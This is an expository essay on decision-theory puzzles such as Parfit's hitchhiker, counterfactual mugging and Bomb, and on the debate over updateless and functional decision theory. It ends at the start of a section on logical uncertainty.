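A case named after the philosopher Derek Parfit shows the problem most simply. A hitchhiker with no cash is dying of thirst in the desert. A driver who is very good at reading faces will take someone to town only if that person will pay $100 on arrival. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve* (2009) makes both people perfectly selfish, which keeps gratitude and honesty out of the calculation. The hitchhiker promises to pay, but the driver sees that the promise is a lie and drives off.

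AlephNeil (2010), in *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, suggests a utility of 0 for being left in the desert and 10 for being rescued, minus 1 for paying. In town, paying leaves the hitchhiker with 9 and refusing leaves 10. Neither CDT nor EDT recommends paying then, because paying can't cause the rescue and is no longer evidence about it. But in the desert, if the driver predicts perfectly, being someone who will pay is worth 9 and being someone who won't is worth 0. If the driver instead reads both kinds of hitchhiker correctly with probability p, payers average 9p and refusers average 10(1 − p), so payers do better whenever p is above about 0.53.

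If the hitchhiker could sign an enforceable contract in the desert, CDT and EDT would both recommend signing it. The case counts against them only if a rational agent should be able to get rescued without the contract. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) devotes a section to the hitchhiker case in presenting FDT.

### Transparent boxes

Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes is older than LessWrong. Meacham (2009) reports in *Binding and Its Consequences* that Gibbard and Harper used it to show that the argument from riches can also be used against evidentialists.

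Since a player's choice may now depend on what they see, the problem has to specify what the predictor predicts. In *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing*, a perfect predictor considers only what the player would do if they saw the million. The computer scientist Gary Drescher set a stricter condition in his 2006 book *Good and Real*. His predictor puts in the million only for players it expects to take one box whether that box looks full or empty, and it is wrong 1% of the time.

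Under Drescher's rules, players who always take one box average 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while players who always take both average $11,000. But one in a hundred one-boxers sees an empty box, leaves the $1,000 beside it, and gets nothing. The policy that earns by far the most on average therefore sometimes requires an act that is plainly bad for the player.

Transparent boxes also make some players impossible to predict. Suppose the predictor fills the box if it expects the player to take one box. Someone who takes both boxes on seeing the million, and one box on seeing none, will make the prediction wrong either way. Meacham's version bars such people from playing. *Decision Theory is multifaceted* describes the same difficulty with a predictor who writes "M" or "N" on paper and hands it to a person who can read it and choose the other letter. A predictor that considers only what the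 player would do on seeing the million avoids the contradiction, because its prediction can be correct even if the box is empty.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz holds that taking both transparent boxes is rational because it guarantees $1,000 more, even though nearly everyone who irrationally takes one box leaves with a million. Lewis gave the same reply to the argument from riches, and evidentialists need it here as much as causalists do.

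### Counterfactual mugging

Hitchhikers who pay have already been rescued, and most people who take only one transparent box can see a million dollars in it. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a case in which you are asked to pay without having gained anything. An honest predictor tells you that it has tossed a fair coin. On heads, it would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay $100 when asked after tails. The coin landed tails, and the predictor asks you for the $100.

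| | Tails | Heads | Average before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who would pay | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Someone who would refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, being willing to pay has an expected value of (0.5 × $10,000) − (0.5 × $100) = $4,950. After the coin lands tails, paying loses $100, because the $10,000 is no longer available.

Vladimir Nesov ruled out the easier reasons for paying. You hear of the game only after the toss, so you could not have committed yourself in advance. You will never meet the predictor again, so a reputation for paying is useless. Nesov also stipulates that the coin is deterministic, so you cannot justify paying by appealing to parallel quantum worlds where it landed heads. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, refusing is the right choice under both CDT and EDT.

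A reader of Nesov's post traced this kind of case back to Joshua Von Korff, whose ideas the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had described in 2007. According to Issa Rice's *Timeline of decision theory*, Von Korff also had a decision procedure under which an agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the smoking lesion case.

### What timeless decision theory could not do

In July 2009 Yudkowsky announced that he had worked out but not yet written up a theory that handled Newcomb's problem, the prisoner's dilemma and Parfit's hitchhiker. The central instruction of this theory, timeless decision theory (TDT), as Yudkowsky summarised it in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), is to choose as though you control the output of the abstract computation you are carrying out. Newcomb's predictor has in effect worked out the result of the same computation, so the closed box holds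 the million if that result is "one box". Whether Susan has the smoking lesion doesn't depend on the result of her computation, so she may smoke.

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) claimed that TDT agents take one box, choose as CDT agents do in a medical case resembling the smoking lesion, and cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma. He also claimed that on a large class of problems, followers of EDT or CDT would choose to imitate a TDT agent if they could. This claim draws on his main test for a theory, reflective consistency, which a theory passes if agents who follow it have no reason to rewrite themselves to follow another.

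TDT fails that test in counterfactual mugging. A TDT agent still updates on what it observes, so when the predictor asks for money, the agent already knows that no output of its computation will win the prize. Yudkowsky thought the only reflectively consistent answer was to pay, since an agent that expected many such offers would rewrite itself to accept them, but he admitted he had no general theory that gave this answer. The LessWrong Wiki describes TDT's verdict as apparently undefined. The claim about Parfit's hitchhiker seems to face the same difficulty, because the hitchhiker also knows, once in town, that the rescue has already happened.

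According to Yudkowsky, TDT also had no general answer when each agent's decision depended on how the others' decisions depended on its own. It did work when other agents' decisions depended directly on the agent's own choice, as the predictor's does in Newcomb's problem, or when all the agents were in symmetrical positions.

### Dai's updateless rule

The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed a solution to the mugging on 13 August 2009. Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* treats an agent as a program that receives an input X, made up of all its memories and observations, and returns an output Y. The world is also a program, or several possible ones, which may run the agent's program in more than one place. The agent has preferences about how all these world-programs turn out. The rule, later called UDT1, is to return the output with the highest value of

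EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

In this notation from *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011), E is a complete account of how the world-programs might run, U(E) is its utility, and M(X, Y, E) is the probability of E if the agent's program returned Y on input X. An ordinary agent would first eliminate the worlds that X rules out. A UDT1 agent skips this step, which is why the theory is called "updateless".

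Suppose the agent in Nesov's case starts with $100. If its program pays on the input "tails", it ends with $0 in the tails world and $10,100 in the heads world, an average of $5,050. If its program refuses, it ends with $100 in both. The agent therefore pays. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (cousin_it, 2010) explains that the agent gives no special importance to being in the tails world. It considers what its decision implies in each of the two worlds, whose weights never change.

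UDT1 agents still learn from experience, because their outputs can depend on their inputs. In an example of Dai's, an agent predicts the colours of balls drawn without replacement from an urn that holds five red and five white. To get the best average score, it should give red a probability of 1/2 for the first draw, and 4/9 for the second if the first ball was red. Ordinary updating gives the same probabilities.

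An agent who follows UDT takes one box, pays the driver and pays the mugger. AlephNeil argues that the agent also smokes in the smoking lesion case, because it chooses what its program will do and so should disregard the supposed correlation between the lesion and that choice. One reader thought this looked like cheating. If the lesion does partly determine how people decide, disregarding the correlation changes the case.

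Dai left open how UDT1's "mathematical intuition" would estimate what follows from each output, and how to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs.

### Two copies who must choose differently

In February 2010 Dai found a simpler fault. Someone copies an agent, gives the copies the numbers 1 and 2, and asks each to choose A or B without communicating. If they choose differently, each gets $10. Otherwise neither gets anything.

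To evaluate A with UDT1, copy 1 has to work out what returning A on input "1" implies about the output on input "2". If it implies that copy 2 also returns A, then by symmetry returning B implies that copy 2 returns B, and both options look worthless. If it implies that copy 2 makes the opposite choice, then A and B both look worth $10, and copy 1 may as well pick A. But copy 2 reasons the same way and also picks A, so they get nothing.

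The repaired version, UDT1.1, sets the input aside and compares whole policies, which Dai called input-output mappings. For each mapping f, the agent calculates

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

It first finds the best mapping, then looks up what that mapping prescribes for the input it received. The two copies have four possible mappings. Two of them give both copies the same letter and earn nothing, and the other two earn $10 each. Because both copies run the same calculation, they choose the same $10 mapping, say A for copy 1 and B for copy 2, and each gives the letter assigned to it.

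One could fix UDT1 by giving the copies beliefs about how their outputs are connected, so that copy 1 expects copy 2 to choose B and copy 2 expects copy 1 to choose A. But whoever chose those beliefs would have to solve the problem first.

UDT1 can fail in a similar way in Drescher's transparent boxes problem. An agent using UDT1 must choose what to do if the box is full and what to do if it is empty. If it assumes that it would take both boxes in one case, it gains nothing by leaving the $1,000 in the other. Unless it believes that the two choices are linked, it can settle on always taking both boxes, which averages $11,000. An agent using UDT1.1 compares complete policies and finds the one that averages $990,000.

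### Ties between equally good policies

UDT1.1 found two winning mappings for the numbered copies, and both copies had to pick the same one. *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma* (loops, 2026) describes a larger problem of this kind. A thousand agents with the same deterministic decision procedure can each pay $1 to volunteer. If at least one volunteers, everyone who didn't gets $1 million. Volunteers get nothing, and each agent cares only about its own winnings.

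If all the agents have the same observations, they all do the same thing. Either everyone volunteers and loses $1, or nobody does and everyone gets nothing, so they should not volunteer. Now give them serial numbers from 1 to 1,000. CDT and EDT agents still refuse. But an agent that chooses a policy before taking its number into account can choose one under which a single agent volunteers. This earns an average of about $999,000. (loops discusses a version of FDT that chooses policies, which works like UDT1.1 here.)

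There are a thousand such policies, one for each possible volunteer, and all are equally good on average. Neither maximising expected utility nor the published account of FDT determines which to pick. Identical agents will break the tie identically, so exactly one will volunteer. If agents follow the same theory but break ties differently, the wrong number may volunteer. For example, if agent 1's program picks the highest number and agent 1,000's picks the lowest, each leaves the job to the other, and there may be no volunteer.

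A reader asked whether a good theory should have to pick arbitrarily here instead of tossing a coin. If the agents could randomise, each would do best to volunteer with a probability of about 0.7%. They would then win about $992,000 on average, so relying on chance reduces their winnings by less than 1%. In Dai's problem it halves the average winnings, because two copies who each toss a fair coin choose differently only 50% of the time.

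Like someone facing Nesov's mugger, the agent whose number comes up accepts a loss for a benefit that it would have received only if things had gone differently. loops points out that an agent that already knew its number would not want to adopt the theory if the tie would be broken against it. Dai's repair is also straightforward only for agents with the same program and preferences. He suspected that agents who differ might have no general way to reach a good and fair result by reasoning about how their decisions are connected.

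### Earlier versions in philosophy

Philosophers had already explored much of this. In 1990 Edward McClennen defended resolute choice, in which an agent carries out a plan it has adopted even when abandoning it would look better at the time. David Gauthier argued in 1994 for choosing between whole plans, and Michael Bratman had developed a related account of intentions in 1987.

In 2004 Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne published a case that has no predictor. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one by one at ever shorter intervals. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, but if she takes infinitely many pieces she will be expelled from Eden, which is worth −10. Taking or refusing any single piece makes no difference to whether she takes infinitely many, so each piece is worth taking. She takes them all and ends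 up with −9. Arntzenius and his colleagues blamed this on Eve's inability to bind herself to stopping, not on decision theory.

Meacham's answer is that a version of the case in which Eve can bind herself is a different decision problem. Telling her that she would have done well in that one does not excuse a theory that leads her to disaster in this one. He shows that a theory can do better by describing a rule that tells agents to do what they would have bound themselves to do. The rule assigns each complete strategy CS the value

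Σ ic(w given CS) × iu(w)

where ic and iu are the agent's initial probabilities and utilities, and w ranges over possible worlds. Agents then act on the strategy with the highest value. Unlike resolute choice, the rule needs no earlier commitment, so it can apply to a mugging that comes without warning.

Meacham's draft is dated May 2009, three months before Dai's post, and its rule is updateless in the same sense. Dai added the idea of treating the agent as a program whose output may matter wherever someone runs or predicts it. Philosophers have also come close to that idea. In 2012 Wolfgang Spohn argued that causal decision theorists should take one box after all, using models that include how an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions cause their actions.

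Meacham did not claim that his rule was correct, and noted that it has counterintuitive results of its own. For example, suppose someone with a drinking problem enjoys the atmosphere of the local bar, but expects to give in and drink if they go. The rule recommends going, because the best complete strategy is to go and not drink.

### Paying after the coin has landed

One argument for paying Nesov's mugger starts from the premise that it is good to be someone who pays. Suppose the predictor told you that you would have received $10,000 if it hadn't predicted that you would refuse to pay after tails. You would wish you were someone who paid. A reader of Nesov's post argued that if you want to be a person who pays when asked, you had better pay when asked. Schwarz's view of the transparent boxes suggests the reply that being disposed to act irrationally can be beneficial.

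Another argument uses a symmetrical game that a reader raised in the comments on *Decision Theory is multifaceted*. The predictor asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and gives you $10,000 if you would have paid had it landed the other way. People who always pay are certain to gain $9,900, and people who always refuse get nothing. The post's author objected that after seeing heads, you would gain more by refusing, provided you would have paid on tails. The reader replied that someone who lets the result sway them after heads will do the same after tails, and so get nothing. The game shows that ignoring the other outcome can leave you with less money. But people who always pay in this game receive the $10,000, whereas nobody who pays Nesov's mugger does.

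Other readers attacked the calculation made before the toss. They argued that there might be a rival predictor who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused the mugger. If p is the probability of meeting the rival instead of the mugger, being willing to pay is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and being unwilling is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is the better policy only if p is below about 0.33. An agent who met the mugger would normally stop considering the rival, but an updateless agent still has to count the worlds that contain the rival. Defenders answered that a mugger alone was always more probable than a mugger and a rival together, and that a third predictor who rewards payers is about as likely as one who rewards refusers. Whether an updateless agent should pay therefore depends on the probabilities it initially assigned to these predictors.

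Raising the stakes makes the policy harder to accept. In one reader's version, the predictor would have explained how to build safe artificial intelligence if the coin had landed heads, but it landed tails, so the predictor asks you to murder fifteen people. Another reader answered that anyone who believes they are in this situation is more likely to have gone insane. That may be good advice, but it doesn't answer the question, because the predictor is real and honest by assumption.

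A more conciliatory view is that UDT describes which commitments are worth making, and CDT or EDT describes what to do without one. Everyone agrees that it would be good to commit, before the toss, to paying. People who have made a general commitment to act as they would have wanted to bind themselves can then pay the mugger without believing that paying is otherwise rational. This view accounts for both intuitions, but it gives people who never made the commitment no reason to pay, and after tails it is too late for them to gain by making it. Meacham would presumably object, as he did in Eve's case, that a theory should also guide agents who did not bind themselves.

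The two sides may also be assuming different values. UDT assigns utilities to the histories of all the possible worlds together, so it has no obvious way to represent caring more about the person you turned out to be than about the person you might have been. Most people care in this way, and someone who does has a reason to keep the $100. Dai has since described the mugging as a puzzle without a definite answer, though he is more confident that developers should build AI systems that pay.

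Nesov's story also doesn't specify the point from which to measure an agent's prospects. *Decision Theory is multifaceted* lists several candidates. If the starting point is the moment of decision, the player knows that the coin landed tails and should refuse. If it is the player's first conscious moment, or the creation of an AI system, the toss is still to come and the player should pay. It could even be the beginning of the universe. The "initial probabilities" in Meacham's rule are similarly ambiguous. They might be the agent's first actual beliefs, the beliefs a person should have without any evidence, or those of an ideal person in the agent's place. With an ordinary coin, any starting point before the player learns the result favours paying. But if the "coin" is a mathematical fact, such as a distant digit of pi, an agent with enough computing power could have known the result from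 the start.

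## Functional decision theory and the cases against it

Wei Dai left open how an updateless agent should work out what would follow if its program returned a different output. Functional decision theory (FDT) gives a partial answer. In the 2017 workshop version of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein call it a generalisation of Dai's theory and a successor to Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory. An FDT agent asks which output of its own decision procedure would lead to the best outcome.

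### The formula and subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares express both CDT and FDT using the "do" operation, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl devised. To apply do(Z = z), the agent imagines setting Z to z, updates whatever depends on Z, and leaves everything else unchanged.

- CDT: choose the a that maximises E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)
- FDT: choose the a that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

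Here E(V) is expected utility, x is what the agent has observed, P is its probabilities, and G is a graph of what depends on what. A CDT agent imagines its body acting differently, while an FDT agent imagines its decision procedure giving a different answer to the input P, G and x. The FDT agent therefore also imagines a different result wherever else that procedure runs. A CDT agent uses x to rule out worlds. An FDT agent uses x to identify which input it is answering, so it can give weight to worlds in which it would never have observed x.

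FDT's graph has to include more than causal relations. Suppose two calculators each add 6288 and 1048. Neither affects the other, but both show 7336 because both displays depend on the same sum. Yudkowsky and Soares call this subjunctive dependence. If both calculators are also pink, that is only a coincidence, and repainting one would not change the other. On their view, a good predictor's forecast and the agent's choice are related like the two displays, while the smoking lesion and the choice are related only like the two colours.

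The formula picks one act for one input. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that picks a whole policy and then takes the act that the policy assigns to the input, which is the change Dai made for his two numbered copies. Their paper uses the simpler version because, as far as they can tell, the two differ only in some problems involving several agents.

FDT handles three familiar cases as follows:

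- *Newcomb's problem.* With a 99% accurate predictor, the output "one box" is worth $990,000 and "both boxes" is worth $11,000, so the agent takes one.
- *The smoking lesion.* The chance of cancer is the same whatever the procedure returns, so the agent smokes.
- *Parfit's hitchhiker.* The output "pay" makes a rescue worth $1,000,000 very likely and costs $1,000, so the agent pays.

Neither EDT nor CDT gives all three answers. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that an agent who reasons this way has "the optimal predisposition for whatever fair dilemma she encounters", and that they know of no fair problem in which FDT systematically does worse than a rival. Elsewhere, though, they write that they do not know whether FDT is optimal and cannot yet define fairness.

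They also admit that nobody has a general method for finding subjunctive dependences comparable to Pearl's methods for finding causes. It is also unclear how to reason about a function returning an output that it does not actually return.

### Death in Damascus and Death on Olympus

Levinstein and Soares developed the case for FDT in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (*Journal of Philosophy*, 2020). In their version, survival is worth $1,000, fleeing to Aleppo costs $1, and Death predicts perfectly. A causal agent who deliberates as Joyce suggests ends up with a 50.05% chance of staying and a 49.95% chance of fleeing, and dies either way. An FDT agent treats the entry in Death's appointment book as depending on the output of its own decision procedure. It therefore expects to die in Damascus if it stays and in Aleppo, a dollar poorer, if it flees, so it stays. In Dicing with Death, the FDT agent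 buys the coin.

Levinstein and Soares wanted a case that also counts against versions of CDT that might buy the coin. In Death on Olympus, the agent can go to Aleppo or Damascus for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Anyone who dies there gets to talk to the gods, which is worth $1,501, or $500 after the cost of the climb. Escaping Death is worth $1,000.

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
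|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Both cities have higher payoffs than Olympus in every column, so any standard version of CDT rules out climbing. But Death will be wherever the agent goes, so an agent who goes to either city gets 0 and one who climbs Olympus gets 500. FDT and EDT both recommend climbing.

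The Olympus case is less decisive than its inventors suggest. They concede that Newcomb's problem cannot settle anything, because intuitions about it are divided, and they present their own cases as clearer. But Olympus has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, in that people who take the dominated option end up with more. A committed two-boxer can say that the climber gave up at least $500 by not going to a city, just as the one-boxer gave up $1,000.

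FDT also has trouble with Egan's cases. In Psychopath Button, Soares and Levinstein suppose that being a psychopath depends partly on what one would do. Whether Paul is a psychopath then depends on what his procedure returns, and FDT recommends not pressing the button. In Murder Lesion, they suppose that 20% of people have the lesion, and that it works by hard-wiring some people to shoot regardless of what FDT recommends. Where FDT controls the act, the chance of a lesion is still 20%, so shooting is worth (0.2 × −30) + (0.8 × 10) = 2, and FDT recommends it, contrary to Egan's intuition. Soares and Levinstein answer that the link between shooting and the lesion comes from people whose acts FDT does not control. They note, however, that one could model Psychopath Button in the same way. With the 1% chance of psychopathy used earlier, FDT would then recommend pressing. The verdict therefore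 depends on how one draws the graph, and FDT has no rule for drawing it.

### Blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate FDT's treatment of threats with a blackmail case. A blackmailer has written a program that will publish a secret, costing the victim $1,000,000, unless the victim pays $1,000. The blackmailer runs the program only after predicting that the victim will pay. Once the program is running, CDT and EDT recommend paying. FDT recommends refusing, because victims whose decision procedure returns "refuse" are rarely threatened. If the blackmailer mistakenly threatens 0.09% of refusers, refusing costs $900 on average, which is less than the $1,000 cost of paying. If the error rate is 0.11%, refusing costs $1,100 on average and FDT recommends paying.

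Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it, and published his objections in 2018 in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Suppose you can escape ruin by paying a very reliable blackmailer just $1, and you will never be in such a situation again. Schwarz thinks it would be insane to refuse. Once you have received the threat, he writes, "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table," so it doesn't help you that people who refuse are blackmailed less often.

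One defender replied in 2022 that FDT may well pay in this case. By the arithmetic above, if ruin costs $1,000,000, FDT refuses to pay $1 only if the blackmailer mistakenly threatens fewer than one refuser in a million. Schwarz accepted the point but answered that the objection holds as long as one blackmailer that reliable is possible.

Schwarz's deeper complaint is that FDT confuses having a useful disposition with choosing rationally. He grants, as he does for the transparent boxes, that an irrational disposition can be useful, but points out that an agent can get the same benefit without changing its decision theory. A causal agent with enough pride would refuse because it would rather be ruined than submit. The same defender objected that this blurs the distinction between an agent's goals and its strategy for reaching them. If changing an agent's desires were always an acceptable way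 to fix its behaviour, no case could count against any theory.

Yudkowsky and Soares give their own argument against separating the disposition from the choice. They apply Yudkowsky's test of reflective consistency, which CDT fails because, by its own standard, its followers should stop using it for future problems of this kind. They also ask whether it would make sense for a parent to hide decision theory textbooks from a beloved daughter for fear that she would do worse by adopting the correct theory. A causalist can answer that the parent is choosing a disposition for the daughter, and that CDT can recommend a disposition without endorsing every act it leads to.

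### Procreation

Schwarz uses a second case to show that FDT goes beyond useful dispositions. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. He would rather exist and be miserable than not exist. If FDT recommended against having children, his father might not have had him, so FDT recommends having children. Someone in his position who followed causal decision theory would not have children and would have a better life.

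In Blackmail, the agent's disposition affects whether the threat arrives, but here the son's disposition has no effect on his father. An engineer who wanted to give the son a good life, and who treated the father's choice as fixed, would not design the son to follow FDT. The case therefore challenges the claim that FDT is the most useful theory to have.

Defenders have made two main replies. The first is that the father could not have faced the same choice. If he did, he too owed his existence to a father who faced it, and so on back through the generations. The first ancestor had no such reason to have children, so under FDT he would have had none, and the line would have ended. Schwarz answers that he said only that the son has reason to believe his father faced the same choice. CDT and EDT can both be applied to an agent who believes this.

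The other reply is that the comparison is unfair, because the causal son has a father who followed FDT and so exists whatever he decides. If each son's father had followed the same theory as his son, the causal son would probably never have been born. That is a good reply if one is comparing whole families, but the son of an FDT father would still do better with CDT. Whether FDT recommends having children also depends on how similar the two decisions must be for one output to determine both. Schwarz has said he would change his mind if someone showed him the proper calculation.

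### Bomb

The best-known counterexample to FDT comes from the philosopher William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). In it, you must take one of two open boxes, Left and Right. Left contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death if you take it. Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, simulated you to find out which box you would take. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted that you would take Right, and left it empty if she predicted Left. She errs only once in a trillion trillion predictions. She left a note saying that she predicted Right. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your behaviour again.

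CDT and EDT recommend paying the $100. FDT recommends taking Left, because if your procedure returned "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have returned it too, and there would be no bomb. Even with the bomb there, the predictor is wrong only if you take Left, so an FDT agent who does is one of the extremely rare people she misjudged.

People who would take Left burn to death once in 10²⁴ times and otherwise pay nothing, while people who would take Right always pay $100. Taking Left is therefore the better policy on average unless burning to death is worse than losing $10²⁶.

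MacAskill argues that FDT's verdict in Bomb violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain of each option's outcome should choose the one with the most utility. He considers the principle a constraint on any plausible decision theory, and finds the verdict worse than anything EDT or CDT recommends.

A reader of MacAskill's post noticed that he does not specify what the simulated person sees. If the simulation sees an empty Left box, you can plan to take Left when it is empty and Right when it holds a bomb. The simulation then takes Left, so the predictor almost always leaves the box empty. If she errs, you take Right, pay $100 and live. An updateless agent would adopt this plan, so Bomb is a counterexample only if the simulation also sees a bomb.

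Demski's reply applies even then. He holds that a decision problem should specify how agents come to be in it, and that we should judge agents by how well they do across everything that process might produce. By that standard, Left is the right choice. MacAskill had objected that judging by earlier beliefs gives absurd results in ordinary cases. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but then tasted both and preferred hummus. Your earlier beliefs favor avocado, but you should obviously choose hummus. Demski answered that the best policy by your earlier beliefs was to choose whichever you turned out to like. That resolves the sandwich case, but in Bomb the best policy sometimes requires an act that is terrible for the person carrying it out, and Demski accepts this.

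Guaranteed Payoffs is also less neutral than it looks, because it forbids Parfit's hitchhiker from paying the driver once in town, just as it forbids taking Left. MacAskill can accept this because he evaluates acts and characters separately. On his preferred view, which he calls global CDT, keeping the money may be the right act even though the right sort of person to be is one who pays. But anyone who thinks paying the driver is itself the rational act cannot use Guaranteed Payoffs against FDT.

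### When two processes run the same computation

FDT assumes there is a fact about which other things run or represent the agent's procedure. MacAskill doubts this. A foreign calculator might show a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. If the sign has its usual meaning there, the foreign calculator computes the negative of each answer, but if people there use it to mark positive numbers, the two calculators compute the same thing. MacAskill thinks the physical processes alone don't determine which of these is true. If he is right, there is no fact about whether a predictor's simulation runs the agent's procedure, and so no fact about what FDT recommends.

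A defender could answer that the calculators need not run the same algorithm, since both displays depend on the same sum whatever the minus sign means. This does not answer the second part of MacAskill's argument. On most accounts of computation, one physical process can count as running many algorithms at once, if its states can be suitably matched to theirs. Some part of the US economy might happen to match your decision procedure. Imagining a different output from that procedure would then mean imagining a different economy, even though the economy has nothing to do with your choice.

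A related objection concerns predictors who do not simulate anyone. Suppose Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and the predictor asks only where you are from. Levinstein and Soares accept that FDT recommends taking both boxes in a similar case, where 99% of blue-eyed people take both and the predictor looks only at eye colour. MacAskill replies that this gives up much of the theory's appeal, since people who favour one box do not usually do so because they think the predictor has simulated them. FDT also draws a sharp line between similar cases. If a physical condition both inclines people to take one box and causes the money to be there, FDT recommends two boxes. If the money is there because someone examines the condition and predicts the choice from it, FDT may recommend one. MacAskill finds it implausible that adding an unsophisticated observer could make such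 a difference.

Levinstein and Soares sometimes describe dependence more broadly. They allow that Death might look up the agent's location in a reliable appointment book, knowing nothing about the agent's reasoning, and they still count the entry as depending on the agent's procedure. With a broader notion, FDT gets fewer of these cases wrong by one-boxers' standards, but it becomes harder to explain why eye colour is excluded. Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that there is no full theory of when two algorithms are similar enough.

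Some of FDT's supporters concede the problem. In the forum thread *Anyone want to debate publicly about FDT?*, one participant who considers FDT a major advance also calls it broken, partly because it assumes a unique way of matching physical systems to functions. Demski replied to MacAskill that the vagueness was partly deliberate, since FDT was meant as an umbrella term for a family of theories, and that Dai's updateless theory is more precise for single-player problems. This reply supports the general approach more than it supports the 2017 claim to have found "a single simple decision rule".

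### What a choice is evaluated on

The two sides agree about nearly all the facts in these cases. Both accept that someone who sees the bomb and takes Left will burn, and that people who would take Left do better on average. They disagree about which of these facts matters to the choice. Schwarz and MacAskill think an agent should compare the outcomes of its options in the situation it is actually in. Yudkowsky, Soares and Demski think it should compare their outcomes across all the situations its decision procedure helps determine, including ones it now knows it is not in.

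Each side can measure success in a way that favours its own theory. Schwarz would compare how well agents do in each of a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the problems arose. Causal agents do better by that test, because an agent who has already been threatened is better off paying $1 than being ruined. FDT's defenders also count how often each kind of agent is threatened. Schwarz says he cannot prove his test is the right one. Appealing to dominance doesn't settle the dispute either. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that whether one option dominates another depends on what one holds fixed, so each theory has its own version of dominance.

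*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a post from July 2026, says the debate has reached an impasse and suggests that the two sides are trying to do different things. If one side is asking how to build or train an agent and the other is asking which act is best once the agent is in the situation, their answers may be compatible. But Yudkowsky and Soares explicitly offer FDT as a theory of which acts are rational, so accepting this reconciliation would require them to give up part of their claim.

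Cases can still challenge people who have not settled on a theory. Yudkowsky and Soares note that many people would pay Parfit's driver but take both transparent boxes, although in both problems the agent can give up $1,000 after receiving a benefit worth $1,000,000. Bomb is a challenge for people who would pay the driver, since they have to consider whether they would also accept a horrible death for the sake of a policy that usually saves $100.

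A fair case could also count against FDT by its own standard if FDT's followers did worse in it on average, judged from before the situation arose. Schwarz thinks Procreation comes close. But such a result is hard to establish while FDT has no method for finding subjunctive dependences, because a defender can often answer by drawing the graph differently.

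## Puzzles of logical uncertainty

Under FDT, an agent asks what would happen if its decision procedure returned a different output. If the agent is a deterministic computer program, its output on a given input is a mathematical fact. Suppose the program returns "one box" when it faces Newcomb's problem. The statement that it returns "two boxes" is then false in the same way as 2 + 2 = 5, and an agent that can read its own program may be able to prove this. It then has to work out what would follow from something it knows to be impossible.

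*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, illustrates the difficulty with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, and he can compare options by working out which picture each button would produce on the screen. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change, so her choice is itself a fact about that world. If she knew the world in full detail, she would know what she was going to do, and a world in which she did something else would be a contradiction. EDT's formula is undefined for any option an agent is certain not to take, because it divides by the probability of that option, which is zero.

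In practice, planners avoid the problem by leaving themselves out of their models. *How to prove a counterfactual in space pizza court* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026) describes fictional robots that launch pizzas across the asteroid belt and choose a route by simulating the flight. A customer whose pizza took an hour sues a robot, citing a simulation in which another route takes 15 minutes. The robot replies that a complete simulation, which includes the robot itself, never shows it choosing the other route, so nobody can know how long that route would have taken. The judge sides with the customer. The incomplete model is useful because a pizza's flight doesn't depend on how the robot thinks. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction does depend on how the agent thinks, so the agent can't simply leave itself out of its model.

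### Löb's theorem

Researchers study these problems using idealised agents that choose by searching for mathematical proofs. The agents usually reason in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Since a number can encode a proof, some statements in PA are about what PA can prove.

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb published a proof that, for any statement P, if PA can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then PA can prove P. This is surprising because the quoted sentence means only that PA's proofs of P are trustworthy, yet PA can prove it only for statements that it can prove anyway. For example, if PA could prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", it could also prove that 0 = 1. A consistent PA therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is a famous result of Kurt Gödel's.

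The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself:

1. Let S be a sentence equivalent to "if S is provable, then P".
2. Suppose S is provable. Then it is also provable that S is provable. Together these give a proof of P.
3. By assumption, if P is provable, then P is true. So if S is provable, P is true.
4. But that is what S states, so steps 2 and 3 amount to a proof of S.
5. Since S is provable, step 3 gives P.

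PA can carry out these steps itself because its notion of provability meets three conditions that David Hilbert and Paul Bernays first set out in 1939, as the textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* explains. One of them, used in step 2, is that any provable statement can be proved to be provable.

### The five-and-ten problem

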